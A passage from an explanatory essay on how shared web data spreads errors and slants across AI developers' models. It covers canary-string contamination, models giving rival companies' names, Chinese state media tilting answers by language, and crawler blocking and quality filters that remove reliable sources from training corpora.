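The test also shows only how a model continues an old paper, so a user who asks about microscopes may never see the phrase. Even so, an error that nobody planted got into the training data of two competitors and stayed there for several generations of models.

### Marker strings that developers should have removed

A second tracer is a marker meant to keep test questions out of training data. In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included a long, unique string of characters, called a canary string, in its files so that developers could search their data for it and discard any document that contained it. Other benchmarks then included the same string in their own markers, and people put it in blog posts about testing.

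A model has no realistic chance of guessing the string, so one that recites it without looking it up has almost certainly seen it in training. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that models from three developers have done this: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro produces the string reliably.

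The string appears on too many pages to identify a common document. One developer may have picked it up from the benchmark's files and another from a blog post. There is more direct evidence that GPT-4's training data included BIG-bench itself. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) describes a test in which the base model reproduced large portions of the code for several BIG-bench tasks word for word. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that BIG-bench had leaked into the training data.

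For Google, the canary string is weak evidence that the tests leaked. Dave Orr has confirmed that the company doesn't filter out documents with canary strings. It looks for the text of the test questions instead, so a blog post that contains the string but no questions could get through. Anthropic's case is harder to explain, because its public statements strongly imply that it does filter out documents with canary strings.

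The strings show that marked text reached the models of three rival developers, even though any of them could have removed it with a simple search. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method works only if developers know about the markers and act on them. A false news article carries no marker, so it would be harder to catch.

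### Models that give a rival's name

Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models did so on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, Kimi K2.5 called itself Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?* tested 190 models and found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

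Shared web data is one plausible reason models from different developers make the same errors. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies, users accused xAI of copying. An xAI engineer, quoted by The Hindu, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally collected some of them. If that explanation is right, ChatGPT's outputs changed Grok's behavior through ordinary web pages.

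A developer can also train its model directly on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that DeepSeek gathered more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Anthropic has similarly accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of gathering millions of exchanges. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* connects the Moonshot allegation to reports that a later model, Kimi K3, introduces itself as Claude. K3 can also produce the dated version names that Anthropic uses for its models in technical settings.

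That detail is not conclusive. Those version names never appear in the real Claude models' descriptions of themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's answers alone. They could have come from labels attached to the collected exchanges or from technical pages on the web.

A model that gives the wrong name may also just be guessing. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of the same confusion in earlier models, tried to distinguish reuse of another company's model from hallucination, in which a model makes up a plausible answer. If much of the text about chatbots mentions ChatGPT, "ChatGPT" is a reasonable guess for a model that hasn't learned its own name. The error would still come from the web, but only from what is common on it, so a wrong name is much weaker evidence of shared pages than a canary string or the microscopy phrase.

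## How does state control of the media reach models built in other countries?

Governments shape what people publish deliberately and on a far larger scale than the microscopy phrase, which spread by accident. A government that controls its country's media can affect language models built in other countries, even with no power over the companies that build them, because those companies train on web text it has shaped. Most of the evidence concerns China. There is strong evidence that American models were trained on text the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and fairly strong evidence that such text makes their answers more favorable to the Chinese government. It is still unclear how much of this slant comes from state control and how much from other differences between languages.

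### Adding pages and removing them

Governments that control the media flood the web with approved text, and they also remove critical text or stop people from writing it. Flooding and deletion can produce the same mix of pages. Suppose 100 pages criticize a policy and 100 defend it. If the government publishes 300 more defenses, the critical share falls from half to a fifth. If censors instead take down 75 of the critical pages, the share also falls to a fifth (25 of 125). A developer might be able to undo the flooding, especially if the 300 pages are near copies that deduplication can catch. But the deleted pages would still be missing, and the developer might never notice.

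*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) raised this problem before ChatGPT existed. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, after years of intermittent blocks, and people there are more likely to use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. By 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register under their real names, every edit goes through review before it appears, and articles on sensitive subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries on the June Fourth Movement (the 1989 Tiananmen protests) and the activist Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

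Blocking a site can also reduce how much text people abroad add to it, even if the censor doesn't control the site. Yang and Roberts cite research on China's earlier block of Wikipedia, in 2005. Even people outside China contributed less afterward, apparently because they had lost much of their audience.

Yang and Roberts tested whether this affects software by comparing two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The same algorithm produced both sets, one from each encyclopedia. The researchers measured whether words such as "democracy" were closer to words like "stability" or to words like "chaos", and the two sets differed significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. They then trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The programs learned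 from the same headlines and differed only in their embeddings, but they gave significantly different results for headlines that mentioned elections, freedom or the Communist Party.

Word embeddings are much simpler than today's models, and the two encyclopedias differ in ways other than censorship, such as size and contributors. But Yang and Roberts had an uncensored counterpart to compare with the censored text, which researchers who study commercial models don't have.

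### State text in a public training corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the problem from training data to chatbots in six linked studies. The researchers began with state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

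The researchers searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus made from cleaned versions of Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2 to those of a state-coordinated article, where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means the same text. Two research assistants checked samples of the weakest matches (0.2 to 0.3) and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

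About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. The same test with the text of Chinese Wikipedia matched only 0.13%. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The rate for documents about soccer or the weather was close to the overall 1.64%.

Many of the matched documents are web pages that combine several unrelated items, and most aren't reprints of state articles. Much of the overlap is standard official language that has spread across the Chinese internet. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every government and news site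 would therefore keep nearly nine tenths of the matched documents, or somewhat fewer if the researchers' lists of those sites are incomplete.

The 1.64% figure measures how far official wording has spread. A company's page that repeats a paragraph of party slogans could count as a match, but an article that a journalist had cut to please a censor would not, because the method can't detect deletions. Waight and colleagues think the figure understates state influence, because they could identify only some of the state's direct interventions and almost none of the indirect ones.

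### What commercial models have memorized

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on such text, using a memorization test like the one for the microscopy phrase. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that were typical of the other text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet). They counted a completion as memorized if turning it into the real ending meant changing less than 40% of the characters.

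The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the ordinary phrases. Low rates are normal in such tests because models can recite only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for an older model with 6 billion parameters.

Many of the phrases are political formulas. A model perfectly completed one that lists Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". A model could have learned such a formula from a university notice or a quotation in a foreign newspaper rather than from a state article. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of them. This is better evidence that whole state-scripted articles were in the companies'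 data.

### What the text does to a model

A model can train on propaganda without adopting its views, so the researchers tested the effect directly on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies of the model extra pretraining on different Chinese text:

- news articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
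- ordinary documents from CulturaX that didn't match any state-coordinated article

Each copy then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 that had only the post-training. If there were no difference, GPT-4o would rate the copy's answer as more favorable 50% of the time.

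After only 100 training steps, or 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time. The researchers had not saved an earlier copy to test. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a people's democracy.

The unscripted articles had a weaker effect even though they covered similar events, so the scripts themselves seem to matter. The ordinary web documents also made the answers more favorable, but less so. This may be because writing in Chinese tends to be more favorable to China for reasons unrelated to the state, or because censorship has also affected ordinary Chinese web pages. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

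The scripted articles, which were written in Simplified Chinese, also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and was smaller in Korean. Of the last three, Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with Simplified Chinese and Korean shares the fewest. English answers also changed.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 had seen little or no Chinese state-coordinated media before, and the new articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. A commercial developer mixes such articles with a lot of other Chinese text and does far more post-training. The result shows that a fairly small amount of scripted news can change a model's answers and that the change can persist through some post-training, but the experiment didn't measure how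 much GPT or Claude has changed.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

If Chinese training text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model's answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers into one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing which was originally in Chinese. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

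A larger test used 828 prompts about six countries and language models as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Each company's larger model had the higher rate. Judges trained on slanted text might be slanted too, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgments changed them very little.

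Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern, but several models gave more favorable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, which both have close ties with Beijing. This is easier to explain if the models learned from media that follow the Chinese government's foreign policy than if they are simply more polite in Chinese.

Researchers' questions can be unlike what normal users ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 real ChatGPT prompts and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again favored China more in Chinese. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked it to produce text such as a school essay or a work document, so a slant could pass into writing that other people read.

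### Beyond China

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, since one government can then influence most of the text in it. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favor its government in the national language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favorable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

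These models are now old, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the pro-government tilt across 38 countries, probably the original 37 plus China. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the team's companion site, lists nine newer models from five companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

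A correlation of −0.89 means that the countries lie close to a straight line, but it doesn't measure how steep the line is. Each country's score is also an average over about 135 prompts, which smooths out most of the variation, so press freedom would predict any single answer much less well.

The new results aren't strictly comparable with the old ones, because the team changed how it handled refusals. The original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, while the replication dropped every prompt that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the cross-national prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the models' scores are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

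Every newer model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, describes this increase as consistent with earlier findings that larger models memorize more, so it doesn't necessarily mean developers now use more state media.

A comparison between languages would miss the influence of state media if it shifted a model's answers equally in every language. According to *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for China was only 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no difference between Chinese and English, but it was the most pro-China of the nine models in both languages. The gap was small because its English answers already praised China's political and legal systems.

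### Two scripts for one language

Chinese and English differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided part of this problem by comparing Simplified characters, used mainly in mainland China, with Traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can be written in either script with the same words and grammar.

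Researchers first checked whether developers could get text from censored sites. They found content in Common Crawl from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. This count doesn't show how many pages Common Crawl holds from each site or how many remain after curation.

Ahmed and colleagues then asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners. They used 491 random nouns as a control and gave each model each prompt ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people when it was in Simplified characters, but described surveillance, camps and genocide when it was in Traditional characters.

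The researchers looked for differences between the scripts in four ways. The table gives their results for prompts in Chinese.

| Measure | Models with evidence of bias on sensitive subjects | Of those, models that also differed on random nouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the model refused | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| Less opinionated answers in Simplified | 4 of 7 | 2 |
| More answers in Simplified that resembled censored text | 4 of 7 | 1 |
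| Weaker links in Simplified between the subjects and opinionated adjectives | 3 of 7 | 2 |

Every model showed a difference on at least one measure, but the refusals are weak evidence. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction, and in total the models refused more often in Traditional characters, which training on censored text would not obviously cause. On the other three measures, 11 of the 21 comparisons gave the expected result. In five of those 11, the same model also differed on random nouns, so something other than censorship may be partly responsible.

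The finding that the models' answers resemble censored text depends on a classifier trained to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It sorted 91% of a set of news articles correctly, but its results for the two Claude models were the opposite of what would be expected. It classified almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese as censored, and a substantial share of their answers in Traditional Chinese.

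Ahmed and colleagues add evidence that the tilt affects models from Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their evidence about the cause is less convincing, and they acknowledge that cultural differences, or the amount of training text in each script, could explain some of what they found. Writing the prompt in English and asking for an answer in Chinese reduced the bias in most models but didn't remove it.

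### Could something else explain the tilt?

The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. Their languages may have less text on the web, and developers may do less post-training in them. To check whether models are just more positive in these languages, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China instead of the home country. The pattern disappeared, so the tilt is specific to the home government. The tilt persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except in one model when the comparison was with Chinese.

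These checks don't rule out that people in some countries sincerely write more warmly about their governments. But years of controlled news could cause that warmth, so it would be difficult to separate from state control.

Population size also affects which views are most common in a language's text. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond to questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, though DeepSeek was the only model with a statistically significant gap. The study attributes the Western models' gap to censored training data, but it also notes that mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan. Even with no censorship, most text in Chinese would probably reflect mainland views.

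Comparing answers in two languages is more useful for showing that the language of the question changes the answer than for measuring how far the Chinese answer departs from the facts. The gap doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, because English text has its own slants and some of the gap may come from English answers that are too harsh.

Nobody has a version of GPT or Claude that never trained on state-controlled media, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Llama experiment is the closest substitute, but Waight and colleagues concede that they don't know how well it imitates commercial training. They argue that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but that state influence on the training data best explains all six. That seems right for China, where they found text from government scripts in a public corpus, found that commercial models had memorized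 it, and showed that training on it changed an open model's answers. For the other 37 countries, they have evidence only from models' answers.

State influence through data is also weaker than direct control of a developer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models on 145 political questions and found that those built in China refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The language of the prompt mattered less than where the model came from. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. Influence through data still matters because it reaches companies that Beijing can't regulate.

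Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese newspapers print scripted articles to persuade Chinese readers, and foreign developers happen to collect them. But they warn that governments now have a reason to publish with language models in mind, as some covert propaganda networks may already do.

### Why the same slant appears in several companies' models

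Censorship and state media change the web itself, so they affect even developers who run their own crawlers. This makes state control an unusually good candidate for a common-cause failure. Consistent with this, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all lean the same way in Chinese, despite their different owners and methods.

Someone who asks ChatGPT a political question in Chinese and checks the answer with Claude may therefore get a similar slant from both. If they also read English, asking again in English may be a better check than asking another company's model. We can't say how much a second model still helps, because Waight and colleagues report averages for each model, which don't show whether the models slant their answers to the same questions.

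The researchers expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a great deal of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and works in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Suppose a state news agency publishes 20,000 articles. In a language with 200 million documents in a corpus, they would make up 0.01% of the documents. In a language with 100,000 documents, they would make up a fifth, and a much larger share of the pages about the government. Media in many countries cover any one government in English, but few foreign outlets publish in Turkmen. A smaller study of vaccine schedules by the same team suggests that other institutions can also influence models, through text that isn't propaganda. There too, it mattered whether a language was spoken mainly in one country.

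People who speak only such a language are the most exposed to the slant and the least able to check it. Moving abroad doesn't necessarily help, because, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, the slant depends on the language of the question, not on where the user lives. They worry that Chinese speakers who left China to escape censorship may meet it again in an American chatbot.

Funding adds to the imbalance because state-owned media don't depend on subscribers and can leave their articles free for crawlers to collect. Many independent news organizations need paywalls to survive, and some, including the New York Times, have sued to keep AI companies from using their work. Training data may therefore contain more state media and less independent reporting than a well-informed person would read, even in countries where censors have removed nothing.

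## What happens when the same sources are missing from every corpus?

Reliable text can drop out of shared training data even without government interference. Websites block crawlers, publishers ask archives to delete saved articles, and developers' filters discard pages that score badly. So far these losses seem to have little effect on a model's general knowledge, but they matter more for recent journalism, medicine, and writing by people whose English doesn't resemble an encyclopedia's.

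### How a site turns a crawler away

Most sites that refuse crawlers use robots.txt, a text file at the site's root address. Each rule names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should stay out of. A newspaper can close its whole site to OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data, and to Common Crawl's CCBot, while still admitting Google's search crawler. The newspaper can also write one rule for all crawlers.

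A website's robots.txt file is only a request, so crawlers can ignore it. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files. Perplexity, an AI search company, made headlines in 2024 because its crawler ignored them.

A site can also enforce its refusal by having its server, or a company that handles its traffic, check each visitor's name or network address and return an error instead of the page to crawlers it wants to keep out. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for nearly 20% of the internet according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, has made this much easier. It announced in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts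 Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* (2026), Cloudflare also plans to start blocking crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training by default on sites that carry advertising, from 15 September 2026.

### How much of the web is closed

The best-known measurement of crawler refusals comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind the derived corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from domains that fully refused at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, and for the news sites in that group it was nearly 45%.

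Those totals overstate how much text a shared snapshot loses, because they count a site as closed if it refuses any one of the crawlers. Among C4's largest domains, sites that refused OpenAI's crawler held 25.9% of the text, while sites that refused Common Crawl's held 13.3%.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full audit. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, still relies on the 2024 figures. In a different kind of measurement, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

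The 2026 counts of sites that block AI crawlers come mostly from companies that sell scraping tools, and they differ. Thunderbit found that 20.3% of the 10,000 most visited sites block at least one AI crawler, while HasData found 10.3% using the same ranking. Some of the difference may come from how each company treats rules that apply to all crawlers. In a sample of 11,100 popular pages, Zyte found that 12.7% of sites refused an AI crawler by name and another 27.2% refused every automated visitor.

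All these counts show that news sites are far more closed to crawlers than the rest of the web. HasData's figure for news publishers is 56.4%. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checks refuse CCBot, slightly more than refuse OpenAI's or ByteDance's crawlers. However, TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that rules explicitly admitting GPTBot tripled in a year.

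A site's refusal to be crawled mostly affects new text. Common Crawl follows a site's rules on the day of the crawl, so its older snapshots still hold pages from sites that have since blocked it. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of text that FineWeb-Edu had taken from popular sites before 2024, more than 20% came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. A developer who trains on the whole archive may therefore have a newspaper's reporting from 2019 but none from 2026.

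### Is the open remainder less reliable?

Two studies compared reliable news sites with unreliable ones. Both used ratings of news outlets from the organization Media Bias/Fact Check, so they would share any mistakes in its judgments. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) covered 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 outlets.

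| Measure | Reputable or highly factual | Misinformation or low factual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt refuses at least one AI crawler (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| robots.txt refuses CCBot, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| robots.txt refuses GPTBot (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Server blocks ClaudeBot (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 24.8% | 25.6% |
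| Server blocks Anthropic-AI (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Reputable sites use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, and this gap is recent. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. Even among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, ten of the 14 misinformation sites placed no limits on AI crawlers, so the gap exists not only because reputable sites are better known and better run.

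But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested for enforcement (the last two rows of the table) by requesting each site's homepage while posing as one of two Anthropic crawlers. Misinformation sites turned ClaudeBot away as often as reputable ones did, usually without any matching rule in robots.txt. They may just have general protection against bots. The researchers didn't pose as CCBot, so it's unclear how often sites turn Common Crawl away too.

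The robots.txt gap could raise the share of misinformation in a snapshot even if nobody writes anything new. Suppose reputable sites have published 100 articles about a new vaccine and misinformation sites have published 20. If robots.txt blocks CCBot from 48.3% of the first group and 3.1% of the second, about 52 and 19 articles remain, and the share of misinformation rises from 17% to 27%. Every developer who downloads the snapshot starts with that higher share.

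There are signs of such a shift in real data, but they are weak. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from outlets with a high rating for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that strongly partisan sites gained ground. Their estimates of the relative increase range from 12% to more than 50%, depending on the period and on how they define such sites, so the direction is more believable than the size. They don't claim that blocking caused either change. And by one measure FineWeb got better: the share of its text that passed the FineWeb-Edu test of educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. (A persuasive falsehood could pass that test, since it doesn't check facts.)

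### What a model loses

The strongest evidence against the worry is an experiment that Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues report in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). They filtered out every FineWeb-Edu document from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the site had been open when Common Crawl saved it, which removed 8% of the text. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one.

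Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model with less data averaged 42.8% and the one with more data averaged 42.5%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since scores on one of the ten tests varied by five points, in favor of the model with less data.

Copying explains much of this. The researchers found long passages matching New York Times articles in 0.354% of the documents in the full corpus. After they removed the Times and every other site that refused crawlers, the rate was still 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Facts spread even further than wording, since anyone can report them again.

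The losses appeared in narrower areas. The model trained without the closed sites did worse on facts from tables and lists. It was also worse at rejecting false claims that people had written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help with this, which deserves a follow-up because, if they are right, missing journalism makes models easier to mislead with planted falsehoods. Closed medical sites also made a difference. When the researchers added them to the last phase of a longer-trained model's training, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on a test of biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. An earlier version with much less training showed no gain on the biomedical test.

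These results come from small models, and a larger one might have learned more from the missing pages. The tests also tend to cover facts that many sites repeat. If only one local paper reports that a town's water is contaminated, its refusal to allow crawling removes the only account, and a general knowledge test won't reveal the gap.

### Why publishers can't get old articles deleted

Many publishers want Common Crawl to stop crawling their sites and to delete what it has already saved. The New York Times made such a request in July 2023, and says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the archive includes at least 16 million records of its content. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a Times spokesperson said in November 2023 that Common Crawl had complied, but an investigation by The Atlantic two years later found many Times articles still there. The Times then said it understood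 that most had been removed and that work on the rest was continuing.

Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, responded on its behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying to publishers and said the organization acts promptly on requests. But he also said that the archive's files have a fixed format and that "we cannot 'edit' those files after publication without breaking their integrity". Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

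Publishers were not satisfied, and Danielle Coffey, head of the US trade body News/Media Alliance, told MediaPost that Common Crawl was "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken". *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a cease-and-desist letter that another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent in June 2026. The letter demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and remove those it had. It also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was following instructions, but then said after long delays that technical costs had prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

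The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl misled anyone, but Skrenta acknowledges that hiding an article in the index leaves it in the old file. A developer who downloads that file can presumably still train on the article, and a developer who already has C4 has a separate copy that Common Crawl doesn't control. Removal requests have therefore created few gaps in old snapshots and mainly add to the gaps in new ones. Common Crawl's public registry of publishers that want no further crawling includes the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites.

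The same obstacle makes errors hard to correct. If a newspaper retracts a false story, each developer who holds an old snapshot has to find and remove the story separately. Outside checks also become less reliable. Skrenta says that the index may show no captures of a page because of how the index works, even if the archive holds the page. A researcher therefore can't use an empty result to prove that a model never saw an article.

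Publishers have also begun to restrict other archives. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) reports that they fear AI companies will take articles from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, although no publisher has confirmed a case. These limits could make the research described here harder, because both Longpre's team and Steinacker-Olsztyn's used the Wayback Machine to find when sites changed their rules. Fan and colleagues left The Guardian out of their timeline because they couldn't get its history from the Internet Archive.

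### What filters throw away

Curation can still remove a page that a crawler has saved. The simplest filter is a blocklist, such as the lists of domains and offensive words that Google used to clean C4. It drops every page that matches an entry, whatever the context, so blocking a word that appears on pornographic sites can also remove sexual health advice or a discussion forum for gay teenagers.

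Developers build a learned quality classifier by collecting examples of text they consider good, often from Wikipedia, books and news agencies, and training a small model to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that the choice of examples is a value judgment, because text that doesn't resemble them will score badly whatever its merits.

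Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, found that filtering had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Later researchers found similar problems with classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 and ran it on high school newspapers. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), it was more likely to accept text from larger schools and schools in wealthier or urban areas. The same paper reports that Lucy and colleagues tested many filters on website owners' descriptions of themselves and found that removal rates varied with topic and region. Their study, *AboutMe* (2024), included several classifiers that differed only in which text they were trained to treat as good.

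Suppose a snapshot has 1,000 pages about a city's housing, of which 900 are in newspaper English and 100 are by tenants writing in dialect. A classifier keeps 60% of the newspaper-English pages and 20% of the tenant pages, so the tenants' share falls from 10% to 3.6% (20 pages out of 560). If five developers use this classifier, they all keep the same 20 tenant pages, and the other 80 are missing from every corpus. Now suppose each developer uses a different classifier that also keeps 20% of the tenant pages, but chooses them independently of the others. Each corpus still has about 20 tenant pages, so no single model is better informed on average. But only about 33 of the 100 tenant pages are missing from all five corpora (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the other 67 each appear in at least one.

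Developers reuse filters. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that two of Google's large models, PaLM and GLaM, used the same quality classifier. Common Crawl has made reuse easier by adding quality scores from IBM's GneissWeb to its data.

Still, corpus builders have not settled on a single quality filter. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists three large corpora, including RefinedWeb and an early version of Dolma, whose builders used no quality filter. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of how training corpora represent African American Language, covers 16 filters. Some look for text that resembles Wikipedia, while others use a language model to judge quality directly. The filters may be less varied than their number suggests, because several learned from similar examples of good writing and could independently reject the same dialects.

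### Who can fill the gaps

Large developers can get text that is missing from Common Crawl in other ways. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers refused the well-known AI crawlers except OpenAI's, an exception they attribute to licensing agreements. These newspapers' articles may be missing from new open corpora and from some rivals' data, but probably not from OpenAI's.

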